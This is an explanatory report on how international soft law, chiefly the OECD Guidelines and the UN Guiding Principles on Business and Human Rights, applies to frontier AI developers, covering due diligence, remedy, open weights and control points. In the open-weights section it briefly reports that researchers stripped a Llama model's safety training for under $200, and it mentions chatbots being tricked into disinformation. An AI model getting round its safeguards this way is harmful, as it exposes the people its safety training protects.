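# International soft law for companies and the developers of frontier AI

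## Soft-law norms for companies and the firms that build frontier AI

Soft law consists of legally non-binding norms of conduct that states or international bodies issue or endorse. Much of it concerns how governments behave towards one another. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states agreed on principles for their relations during the Cold War but chose not to make the agreement a treaty. A smaller part concerns companies, and its three main instruments are the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, the UN Global Compact and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs). All three are older than the present AI industry, but they cover companies in every sector, including frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

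### Why treaties reach companies only through states

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies cannot sign or ratify treaties, so if governments want one to change what companies do, each government has to pass a law at home and enforce it.

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 works this way. Its parties promised to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official, and Britain now does so through the Bribery Act 2010. A British company that pays such a bribe breaks the Act, and British prosecutors bring the case in a British court. The company does not breach the convention, because it is not a party to it. In the years before the Act, the other parties repeatedly criticised Britain for its inadequate bribery law, but they could do little else to Britain and nothing to British companies through the convention itself.

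International law sometimes gives companies rights directly. Investment treaties, for example, let foreign companies take governments to arbitration. Direct duties are much rarer, and even the International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies. Lawyers disagree about whether states could in principle write duties for companies into a treaty, but states have mostly preferred not to.

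The arrangement works badly when a company operates in many countries, some with weak laws, and its home government takes little interest in what it does abroad. The UN Human Rights Council raised this concern in the preamble to its 2011 resolution on the UNGPs. According to Backer's draft commentary *A First Reading of Definitive Text* (2024), the preamble shows that the Council worried about both states' capacity to regulate and the mismatch between global production and national law.

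### Addressing a company without binding it

Soft law for companies applies to them directly, without national legislation. Governments or a UN body write down what they expect of a company, and the expectation holds wherever it does business, whether or not a local statute requires the same thing. No court will enforce the norm as such, but a company that falls short risks bad publicity, difficult questions from investors or customers, and in some cases a published finding against it.

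In May 2025 the Dutch office that handles complaints under the OECD Guidelines found that Uber had failed to observe them in three respects, including its due diligence on drivers' earnings. The office published its findings with recommendations and committed to reviewing the matter a year later, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). It could not fine Uber or order it to pay anyone.

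Soft law differs from an industry code mainly in who controls the text. Companies write industry codes for themselves. In 2004, for example, electronics manufacturers wrote a code on working and environmental conditions in their supply chains. It is now the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, whose members can amend it by agreement. A company can change its own policy even more easily because it is the only author. The main example of such a policy in AI is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

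Developers have used that freedom. Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Its source was the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of how responsibly developers behave, produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and a panel of outside experts. The most obvious advantage of soft law over the industry's own safety documents is that OpenAI cannot amend the UNGPs, although it can ignore them. Government-brokered pledges, which AI companies have signed since 2023, lie somewhere in between, because a government is involved but the companies have a large say in the wording.

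Soft and binding law also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The OECD Guidelines only make recommendations to companies, but a government that signs up to them must set up a complaints office. Legislators can also draw on soft norms when they write binding ones. The OECD reports that a growing number of the governments that have signed up to the Guidelines are developing policy and regulation that refers to them.

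### The three instruments

The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from governments to multinational enterprises. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly rich market democracies, adopted them in 1976 and last revised them in 2023. Their eleven chapters cover topics including human rights, employment, bribery, consumer interests, technology and tax. The 52 states that have signed up, called adherents, include some that are not OECD members. Each must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and takes complaints about companies operating in or from its country. In 2026 the OECD adopted guidance on due diligence for AI.

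The principal author of the UNGPs was John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist who served as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed his 31 principles in 2011. They cover what states should do, what companies should do, and remedies for people whom companies have harmed. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, classes both the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines as non-binding and treats the UNGPs as a framework for working out the responsibilities of AI companies. Follow-up at the UN is light. The Human Rights Council set up a working group of experts and an annual forum but, as Backer points out, appointed no authoritative interpreter, which left much room for competing readings. If a developer and its critics disagree about whether the UNGPs cover a new risk from an AI model, no UN body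 has the authority to settle the dispute.

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, launched the UN Global Compact in 2000. A company joins through a letter from its chief executive, commits to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and reports each year on its progress. The Compact's office removes companies that stop reporting. The Compact is the only one of the three that applies only to companies that choose to join. The UNGPs cover even firms whose managers have never heard of them.

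### From the 1976 Guidelines to the 2011 endorsement

The OECD Guidelines came out of an argument about multinationals in the early 1970s. Developing countries were pressing for a UN code of conduct, particularly after it emerged that the American company ITT had tried to interfere in Chilean politics. The OECD governments, whose countries were home to most of the multinationals, adopted their own recommendations on 21 June 1976, as part of a package that also promised foreign investors fair treatment. Negotiations on the UN code continued until the early 1990s and then collapsed. The OECD governments kept adding to their text, creating the National Contact Points in 1984 and giving them the job of handling complaints in 2000.

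Annan launched the Global Compact in the same year. He had proposed it to business leaders at Davos in January 1999 as a voluntary bargain in which companies would adopt some basic UN values and the UN would support open markets. It began with nine principles and gained a tenth, on corruption, in 2004.

In August 2003 the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a body of independent experts, approved draft norms on the responsibilities of transnational corporations. The draft used the language of obligation. Companies would have had to protect and promote human rights within their spheres of influence, as well as respect them, with UN monitoring and reparation for victims. Human rights organisations welcomed the draft, but the main international business federations and many governments opposed it. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the intergovernmental body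 the experts reported to, declared that it had never asked for the document and that the draft had no legal standing.

In April 2005 the Commission created the mandate that Ruggie then took up. Ruggie, who had advised Annan on the Global Compact, soon set the draft norms aside because he thought they made exaggerated legal claims and blurred the roles of states and companies. His 2008 report, "Protect, Respect and Remedy", proposed a simpler division of labour: states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy. Ruggie used "duty" for a legal obligation and "responsibility" for what society expects of a company whatever the law says.

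The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, extended Ruggie's mandate in June 2008. In its resolution, the Council insisted that states had the primary responsibility for human rights and accepted that companies had a responsibility to respect them. Ruggie circulated draft principles in November 2010, revised them substantially after public comment and presented the final text in March 2011. The Council endorsed it on 16 June. Ruggie had suggested the word "endorse." "Verbs in UN resolutions matter for legitimacy purposes," he wrote later, in a passage that Backer quotes, and by his account nobody had used this one before for a text that governments had not negotiated. The OECD governments added a human rights chapter to their Guidelines in the same year. Some states still wanted binding rules, and negotiations on a UN treaty on business and human rights have been under way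 since 2014.

Governments disowned the 2003 draft, which placed legal obligations directly on companies, and accepted without a vote the text that did not. This contrast is limited evidence, because the draft had other weaknesses besides its binding tone. For example, its experts had moved well ahead of the governments they were advising. Anyone who proposes international norms for AI companies should still expect governments to have the same preference, at least at first.

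### The frontier developers in late 2026

There is no official list of frontier AI developers, and where the frontier ends is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies in the summer of 2026. The table contains those nine and Moonshot AI, which had the highest-placed Chinese model in the November ranking published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The ranking uses blind votes by users of the Arena website, so it measures which answers people prefer and is only a rough guide to capability. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the top ten places, and Moonshot's came 22nd.

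| Developer | Home state | Ownership in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Private, preparing to list |
| Anthropic | United States | Listed |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company); laboratory in London | Part of Alphabet, listed |
| Meta | United States | Listed |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | United States | Part of SpaceX, listed |
| Mistral | France | Private at its funding round of September 2025 |
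| Alibaba Cloud | China | Part of Alibaba, listed |
| Z.ai | China | Listed |
| DeepSeek | China | Private, preparing to list |
| Moonshot AI | China | Private, preparing to list |

Five of the ten developers are American and four are Chinese. A longer list would add more Chinese firms, including Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and StepFun, but would not change the geography much. The Independent (2025) counted Google DeepMind as a US company, which is correct by ownership, but its London laboratory also connects it to the British contact point.

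Several of the ownership entries are recent. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history. OpenAI filed for an offering in June and had hoped to list by the end of the year. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that the company would not rush. By December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

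In China, Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot is aiming to list there in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). DeepSeek is aiming for Shanghai early that year, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Those dates could slip because share prices have fallen sharply and, according to a report relayed by The Straits Times, China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings.

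### Could norms for companies add to agreements between states?

With so few developers in so few countries, the natural approach is for the governments concerned to agree on rules and impose them at home. A treaty on frontier AI between the United States and China, if enforced, would cover nine of the ten companies in the table, and there might be little need for norms aimed at companies. The argument for such norms is that a treaty might come late, leave out important things, or not be enforced by one of the two governments. Axios drew a similar conclusion from the Future of Life Institute's findings, writing that the industry's voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

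The existing instruments have the practical merit that governments have already agreed to them, so nobody has to renegotiate the UNGPs before asking whether Anthropic or Alibaba lives up to them. But they mostly address harm that companies do to identifiable people, such as workers or villagers near a mine, while the gravest fears about AI concern society as a whole. China has not signed up to the OECD Guidelines, so it has no contact point to hear a complaint about DeepSeek's conduct there. And a company that can withstand bad publicity can carry on as before. Whether norms addressed directly to these ten or so firms could still add something to what states agree among themselves depends on how the three instruments have worked in other industries, and on whether AI differs from those industries in ways that matter.

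## The corporate responsibility to respect human rights

The UNGPs are the best of the three instruments to test first because they set out a company's responsibilities in more detail than the Global Compact and because the OECD governments modelled their human rights chapter on them.

Ruggie's 2008 division of labour became the three "pillars" of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Pillar I (Principles 1 to 10) applies states' duty to protect human rights to legislation, enforcement and public contracts. Pillar II (Principles 11 to 24) sets out how companies should meet their responsibility to respect human rights. Pillar III (Principles 25 to 31) covers remedy through courts, government complaints offices and companies' own grievance procedures.

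### What "respect" means

Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing other people's human rights and should address any adverse impact they are involved in, meaning actual or potential harm to those rights. Under Principle 12, these rights include, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two 1966 covenants that turned the declaration into treaty law, and the core standards of the International Labour Organization.

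States have to do more than companies. A government that lets employers use hiring software that discriminates against women may breach its duty to protect human rights, even if no official had any part in making or using the software. It breaches this duty only if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the harm. The employer and the software company are responsible for their own part in the discrimination, including what they failed to do, but they do not have to promote equality elsewhere.

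Good works do not cancel out harm either. A developer cannot make up for a leak of its users' conversations by giving free tutoring software to poor schools. BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises large companies, goes further in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), its guide for people who work on responsible AI. It rejects the idea of "risk tolerance", in which a company decides that it can live with a certain amount of risk and does little about it. Frontier safety frameworks depend on a similar idea, since a developer typically chooses a threshold and applies its strongest safeguards only to models that cross it.

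### Why Ruggie relied on social expectation

Ruggie based the responsibility on what society expects because he could not honestly claim that the law already required what he was proposing. Governments had also declined to adopt the 2003 draft norms, which did make that claim. The expectations, however, already existed. When Ruggie surveyed the world's largest companies, most of those that replied said they had some human rights principles or practices.

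The UN human rights office's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) denies that the corporate responsibility to respect human rights is "just voluntary". It notes that domestic law often imposes similar requirements and that companies write human rights terms into their contracts. A company that falls short can also face the "court of public opinion".

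Philosophers found social expectations a weak foundation for this responsibility, because public opinion can be mistaken or indifferent. Denis Arnold, a business ethicist, argued in 2010 that companies have a moral duty to respect basic rights whether or not anyone expects it of them, because they can reflect on their policies and change them. Wesley Cragg objected in 2012 that warnings about reputation appeal to self-interest, which gives a company no reason to stop an abuse that it can profitably hide.

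Ruggie called his approach "principled pragmatism". He needed a foundation that governments, companies and campaigners could accept without first agreeing on a moral theory, though the UNGPs do not rule out a moral duty as well. Principle 12 ties the content of the responsibility to treaties and declarations, so it does not change with public opinion, and a company cannot reduce it by persuading customers to care less about privacy.

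That is a good answer to Arnold but a weaker one to Cragg, and AI makes Cragg's point more pressing. Public pressure works only if the public notices, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a model ranked her CV, let alone who trained it. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) calls the lack of transparency about AI use a key obstacle to remedy. The report comes from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of experts whom the Human Rights Council appointed to follow up the UNGPs.

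The lawyer David Bilchitz argued in 2010 that the rights in human rights treaties should legally bind companies, and that powerful companies should have positive duties to help fulfil them. Ruggie replied that the UNGPs do not prevent governments from going further, and described their endorsement as "the end of the beginning". In 2017, France made a form of human rights due diligence compulsory for its largest companies. Bilchitz's point about positive duties still matters for AI, because a developer whose model could find security flaws in hospital software has no responsibility under Pillar II to help hospitals fix them unless its own conduct puts the hospitals at risk.

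### The due diligence cycle

Principle 15 calls for a public policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way of providing remedy. Due diligence is a continuing process with four parts:

1. **Assess** (Principle 18). The company identifies the actual and potential harm in which it may be involved, using human rights expertise and consulting the people who might be affected. It does this before a new activity or a major decision, such as a product launch, and repeats it at regular intervals.
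2. **Integrate and act** (Principle 19). It gives someone responsibility for each problem, along with a budget, and takes appropriate action.
3. **Track** (Principle 20). It checks whether the action worked, using indicators and feedback from outside as well as inside the company.
4. **Communicate** (Principle 21). It publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. A company whose operations pose a risk of severe harm should report formally.

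The OECD's version has six steps because it counts the policy commitment and remedy as steps too.

Frontier developers already do something similar when they test a new model, add safeguards and publish the results. But the UNGPs are concerned with risks to people's rights, which may not be risks to the company. They also call for consultation with the people affected, and testing a model in a laboratory does not meet that requirement. The Working Group also warned companies against handing the job to AI. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that none of three leading models scored above 58 per cent overall on questions about human rights law, though its test was a pilot covering only the right to water.

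Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to undo. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (whether it can be put right). Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has leaked millions of users' email addresses and that a police force is using its model to pick suspects from photographs. The leak affects far more people, but a wrongful arrest is much graver for the person arrested, and time spent in prison cannot be given back, so there is a strong case for dealing with the police force first.

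A company ranks the severity of each harm relative to the others it has found. The definition of severity does not include probability, so a small risk of mass death would rank very high, although it is disputed whether the UNGPs cover such risks.

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, restoring what someone has lost or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. This applies even if the company had good policies and could not have foreseen the harm, so careful due diligence alone is not enough to meet the responsibility. Jonathan Bonnitcha and Robert McCorquodale argued in 2017 that the UNGPs mix two meanings of due diligence, a management process and a legal standard of care, and leave it unclear when a careful company is still at fault. Ruggie and his colleague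 John Sherman replied that the UNGPs mean the process. A developer can therefore cite thorough testing as evidence of due diligence, but that testing is a weak response to a claim for compensation.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. Principles 13, 19 and 22 distinguish three forms of involvement, which the table summarises using BSR's definitions.

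| Form of involvement | When it applies | What the company should do | Should it provide remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | The company enables, encourages or motivates another party to do the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes |
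| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | Use its leverage, or try to gain some | Not required, though it may help |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company that lacks leverage should try to get some, for example by offering incentives or acting together with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending its relationship with the other party, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. Ending a relationship is harder when the other party supplies something essential, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see change or decide whether to leave. A company that stays should be able to show what it is doing about the problem and should accept the consequences of staying.

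The boundary between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most because a company that contributes owes remedy. BSR summarises three factors that B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, uses to tell the two apart. The first is whether the company made the harm easier, for example by customising a product in a way that invited misuse. The second is whether it encouraged the harm through design or marketing. The third is the quality of its due diligence. A company that knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing may move from being linked to contributing.

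### Three tests on a general-purpose model

The developer's own handling of personal data is the simplest case. In March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. OpenAI ran the service, and on BSR's definition it caused the harm. It took the service offline, fixed the bug and told the affected subscribers. Training data is a harder case. A developer that infringes privacy by training a model on personal data has also caused the harm, but it may affect millions of people, most of whom will never know. Removing one person's data from a finished model is also difficult, which counts towards severity and is a reason to do the assessment before training.

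In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with sales material and code for a tool that monitored social media for protests against China in Western countries. Whoever operated such a tool would cause the harm to privacy. OpenAI had not designed anything for this purpose and acted when it found out, so it was at most directly linked to that harm. It would have contributed to the harm if it had adapted a model for the client, or had known about the surveillance and kept taking the client's money.

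OpenAI can close an abusive customer's account in minutes, whereas a clothing brand may need months to move its orders from an abusive factory. But the banned customer can switch to a competitor, so the developer has more leverage over access to its own model than over the surveillance. Governments are harder to influence. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Principle 19 supports Anthropic's refusal on surveillance, but it did not protect the company from its own government.

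The hardest of the three cases is the stranger with open weights. Open weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, published so that anyone can download, run and alter it. OpenAI's investigators thought that the surveillance tool itself ran on a version of Llama, which Meta had released in this way. If so, Meta could not have cut off the tool's operators by closing an account.

Meta might not have been directly linked, because that category depends on a "business relationship" and someone who downloads a file is not ordinarily a business partner. However, the definition also includes any other entity directly linked to the company's products, which is broad enough to cover the downloader. Meta's licence, which lists prohibited uses, makes the connection a little closer. The broad reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could reduce its responsibilities by knowing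 less about its users.

A developer that releases a model's weights might even be said to contribute to the harm others do with them. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could strip the safety training from a large Llama model for less than $200, so any developer that publishes weights today can foresee that someone will do so. On the other hand, nearly every general-purpose tool makes some abuse easier, and few people would say that Linux's developers contribute to everything done on Linux computers. The fairest test seems to be how much the release adds to what a wrongdoer could already do, although the UNGPs do not spell this out. In any case, the developer loses almost all its leverage on the day of release, so it has to carry out due diligence beforehand.

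Open release also has benefits for human rights, such as wider access to information, but a developer may not simply offset these benefits against the harm. BSR does allow a company to balance conflicting rights, provided that each restriction is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. In practice, offsetting and balancing could look very similar, and a developer that wants to release its weights will probably say it is balancing.

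### One model and thousands of customers

According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 18, human rights assessment is meant to find "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". A mining company can do this for one valley, but a developer whose model serves hospitals, schools, banks and police forces in a hundred countries cannot do it for all of them. Principle 17 partly addresses this problem by saying that a company with a very large value chain may identify the areas of greatest risk and concentrate on those. For a model developer, these might be customers in policing, recruitment and credit, or in countries with a record of repression.

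The developer can cause harm, contribute to it and be linked to it at the same time. It may cause harm to the people in its training data and be linked to harm by a customer who misuses the model. If its model also marks down women's CVs and a thousand employers rely on the scores, contribution seems the right description for the developer and the employers, since none of them discriminates alone. But the developer's defect is common to every case, and only the developer can correct the model itself. A sensible rule of thumb would be that the developer contributes to harm caused by defects in its model and is linked to harm caused by misuse of a sound one. BSR's example of linkage is a chatbot with "robust safety protections" that bad actors trick into producing disinformation, though how robust the protections have to be is a matter of judgement.

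A developer that monitors how customers use its model can catch a surveillance operation, but only by reading other people's conversations, which itself puts privacy at risk. Monitoring also gives the developer knowledge that could turn linkage into contribution if it fails to act. The words "should have known" reduce, but probably do not eliminate, the incentive to avoid learning of misuse.

Customers can also blame the supplier. The Working Group cites Spain's football league, which the data protection authority fined for allegedly failing to carry out an impact assessment before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. Companies will have many chances to make that argument when several of them stand between a model and the person it harms.

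### What the UN bodies have said about AI

The Working Group's May 2025 report, written for the Human Rights Council's June session, is the most detailed UN text on using AI, but it does not directly cover frontier developers. It deals with states and companies that buy and use AI without developing it, and mostly with systems built for particular tasks. The Working Group noted that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, but it concentrated on the buyers. It found that they often knew little about the effects of the systems they were using.

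The Working Group discusses developers mainly as companies that their customers can press to change. It reasoned that one company usually cannot make a model developer change its practices, but that many companies buying from the same few suppliers could do so together by sharing information and demanding documentation in their contracts. This could work for large corporate customers but is less promising for the small firms that the report describes as short of money and expertise. The Working Group also urged governments to shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm onto companies and public authorities, and called for international red lines against uses such as mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring.

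The UN human rights office has addressed developers more directly. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced a paper on responsible development, a taxonomy of human rights harms and an overview of company practice. The project argued that thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models, the large models on which others build products, would provide a basis for managing risk down the value chain. That puts more weight on the ten or so frontier developers than the Working Group did, which seems right because a customer can rarely inspect or alter the model it buys. The office also reported to the Council's June 2025 session on how companies that design and develop AI can apply the UNGPs, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* summary. A later report to the Council mainly covered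 what states should do.

### Which developers have a policy or an assessment

Meta and Google have the longest records. Meta adopted a corporate human rights policy based on the UNGPs in 2021 and has published several assessments, including BSR's study of its plan to extend end-to-end encryption. Google has also publicly committed to the UNGPs, and in 2019 it released a summary of BSR's assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces. These studies covered particular products or countries, not a general-purpose model. Meta and Google commissioned them, so their omissions matter as well as their findings.

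The other eight developers appear to have no comparable record of published assessments. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration in 2023 when it wrote the principles for training its model Claude, but those principles govern how the model answers, while Pillar II concerns how the company behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage policies that prohibit many abuses of rights, and long safety reports on new models. These documents cover parts of the due diligence cycle, particularly testing and communication, but they cover remedy and consultation with affected people in much less detail.

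## What the OECD asks of companies that build AI

Ruggie finished the UNGPs long before anyone sold access to a general-purpose AI model, and UN bodies have since applied them to AI one report at a time. In February 2026 the OECD instead published due diligence guidance for the whole AI industry, from chip makers to ordinary businesses that use AI. The guidance builds on the OECD Guidelines, which cover more of what a company does than the UNGPs do.

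### Beyond human rights

Governments negotiated the Guidelines among themselves and jointly address them to companies operating "in or from their territories" (OECD, 2023 edition). The Guidelines therefore apply to an American developer wherever it does business, and to a Chinese developer when it operates in an adherent state.

The OECD asks companies to obey local law first. Where that law conflicts with the Guidelines, companies should follow the Guidelines as far as they can without breaking the law.

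The Guidelines also have chapters on matters outside the UNGPs, such as consumer interests, the environment, disclosure and competition. If a developer made its chatbot subscription very hard to cancel, hardly anyone would call that a human rights abuse, but it would clearly concern consumers. Similarly, critics could object to the amount of water a data centre uses without first showing that it infringed anyone's rights.

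The OECD took due diligence from the UNGPs in 2011, according to *Demystifying the Due Diligence Process under the 2023 OECD Guidelines* (Crispim, 2024). It applied due diligence to the environment and bribery as well as human rights, but not to the Guidelines' chapter on science and technology, which mostly encouraged companies to share know-how with the countries where they invested.

That chapter changed more than any other in the 2023 update, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). Governments now expect due diligence on the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology, and on how companies gather and use data. They also expect companies to look at what happens when customers use their products, which matters a great deal to a developer that sells the same model to many customers. Governments asked less of themselves,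 since the revised procedures suggest ways to strengthen National Contact Points but require few specific improvements, according to *The 2023 update of the OECD Guidelines sets stronger standards for companies*.

### Who the AI guidance covers

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) on 19 February, during an AI summit in India. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, civil society and workers' organisations did the preparatory work. The guidance draws on the OECD's AI Principles, a description of trustworthy AI that governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024.

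The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- **Suppliers of inputs** provide data, data labelling, code, computing power, cloud services, chips or capital.
- **Developers and operators** design, build, test, release and run AI systems.
- **Users** put AI to work in their own business, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with a model.

Frontier developers fall mainly in the group of developers and operators, but some belong to all three groups. Google, for example, designs chips and rents out cloud computing, trains its own models, and uses them in its products. Most of the OECD's examples are for developers and operators. The guidance does not cover mining raw materials or manufacturing hardware components because the OECD deals with those supply chains elsewhere.

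The OECD counts distributing open-source software as deployment. On that reading, a developer that publishes a model's weights is itself deploying the model and should carry out due diligence on the release, whether or not the people who download the weights are its business partners. This removes one doubt about how the UNGPs apply to open weights, but it does not settle how far the developer is responsible for what those people do.

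### The six steps for a frontier developer

The table gives one measure from each of the OECD's six steps that a frontier developer could take.

| Step | A measure for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | Set risk thresholds that trigger deeper checks |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | Flag high-risk sales and investigate the customer before approving them |
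| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | Release a model in stages, widening access as evidence about its risks comes in |
| 4. Track the results | Have outside auditors check whether the company kept its own commitments |
| 5. Communicate | Publish information on incidents and on attempts to get round safeguards |
| 6. Provide remedy or cooperate in it | Give the people a model harms, as well as customers, a way to complain and seek redress |

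In step 1, the OECD recommends setting "risk-tolerance thresholds" to sort risks into low, medium and high, although BSR rejects the idea of risk tolerance. Any developer with a frontier safety framework will be familiar with such thresholds, but those frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities. A developer following the OECD would also need to decide how much discrimination or how many privacy complaints should trigger a closer look.

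Checking customers before a sale would help in cases like OpenAI's ban of accounts linked to a surveillance tool, which came after the work had begun. Such checks suit large contracts better than a service that anyone can join with a credit card. For a general-purpose model with thousands of customers, the OECD recommends concentrating on the areas of greatest risk, as does Principle 17 of the UNGPs.

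Unlike the UNGPs, the OECD ranks harms by their likelihood as well as their severity. A remote chance of mass death could therefore rank below a lesser harm that happens every day. The OECD says the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

That depends on estimates that may be unreliable. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that there is little historical evidence on many emerging AI risks, that models change quickly, and that their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. The paper is about governments. Developers know more about their own models, but they also have a commercial reason to choose the lower estimate.

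Staged release is the most useful of the six measures for open weights. A developer might start with a few vetted customers, then offer a paid service that it can switch off, and publish the weights only after months of use have shown what people do with the model. Step 3 also has passages on alignment, training smaller models and halting development, which bear on catastrophic risk.

The OECD leaves companies a fair amount of discretion in steps 4 and 5. A company may use an internal review instead of outside auditors, and it may withhold information for reasons of commercial confidentiality, competition or security. A developer has good reason not to publish a working method for defeating its safeguards, but it could use the same exception to avoid disclosing an embarrassing incident.

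The guidance's sixth step, remedy, adds the most to what developers already do. For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other documents, about 20 in all according to Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. The EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, appear in the lists for the first five steps but not in the list for remedy. That list also omits the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator, but a developer could follow all three documents and still have no way to put things right for a job applicant whom its model had wrongly marked down.

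### When a supplier or customer does the harm

The OECD uses the same three forms of involvement in harm as the UNGPs and illustrates them with invented companies. In its example of causing harm, a company trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them, and the model then leaks the data.

The example of contributing to harm is more useful to frontier developers. A company sells software that reads workers' emails and flags signs of discontent, and a customer uses it to help decide whom to dismiss for trying to organise a union. The OECD considers the seller to have contributed because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked safeguards and the customer had a bad record. The seller has not contributed if a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its own staff, because the stated purpose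 was harmless and the university did not look like a risky customer.

A frontier developer rarely sells a model for a harmful purpose, so it is more likely to be faulted for weak safeguards or its choice of customers than for the model's intended use. A developer that sells access to a police force known for persecuting journalists can hardly defend itself by saying that the model was general-purpose. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not choose who uses it, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. The OECD adds that a contribution to harm must be substantial, and developers will probably rely heavily on that requirement.

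In the OECD's example of a direct link, a company developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys its training images from a firm whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures without support. The buyer is directly linked to that harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. A similar case arose in 2021 and 2022, when Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Some of them later told *Time* magazine that the work had scarred them. On the OECD's reasoning, OpenAI was at least directly linked to the harm, and whether it contributed would depend on what it knew and did at the time.

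### Control points

A control point is a stage in a supply chain where a few companies deal, directly or indirectly, with many others. Smelters are the standard example. An electronics company that wants to know whether its tin helped fund a war cannot visit every mine, but it can check the much smaller number of smelters that process the ore.

The OECD suggests that some large companies in AI may play a similar role, and gives semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (presumably meaning their developers) and very large online platforms as examples. It does not list cloud companies, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google seem to qualify because so many AI companies rent computing power from them.

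The advice is for companies that deal with a control point. For example, a hospital group buying an AI system could check whether the developer of the underlying model does its own due diligence. This would give the group some assurance without requiring it to investigate every data supplier. The group could write this expectation into its contract or join an industry scheme that checks developers for many buyers.

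Companies at a control point can also put pressure on others. The OECD suggests that a seller can keep some leverage after a sale by restricting services that an AI system needs, such as updates or servers. A cloud company could therefore stop providing servers to a developer that ignored serious abuse. A chip maker has less power over chips it has already sold, but it could withhold support or refuse the next order. Both may be reluctant to act, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in the leading developers.

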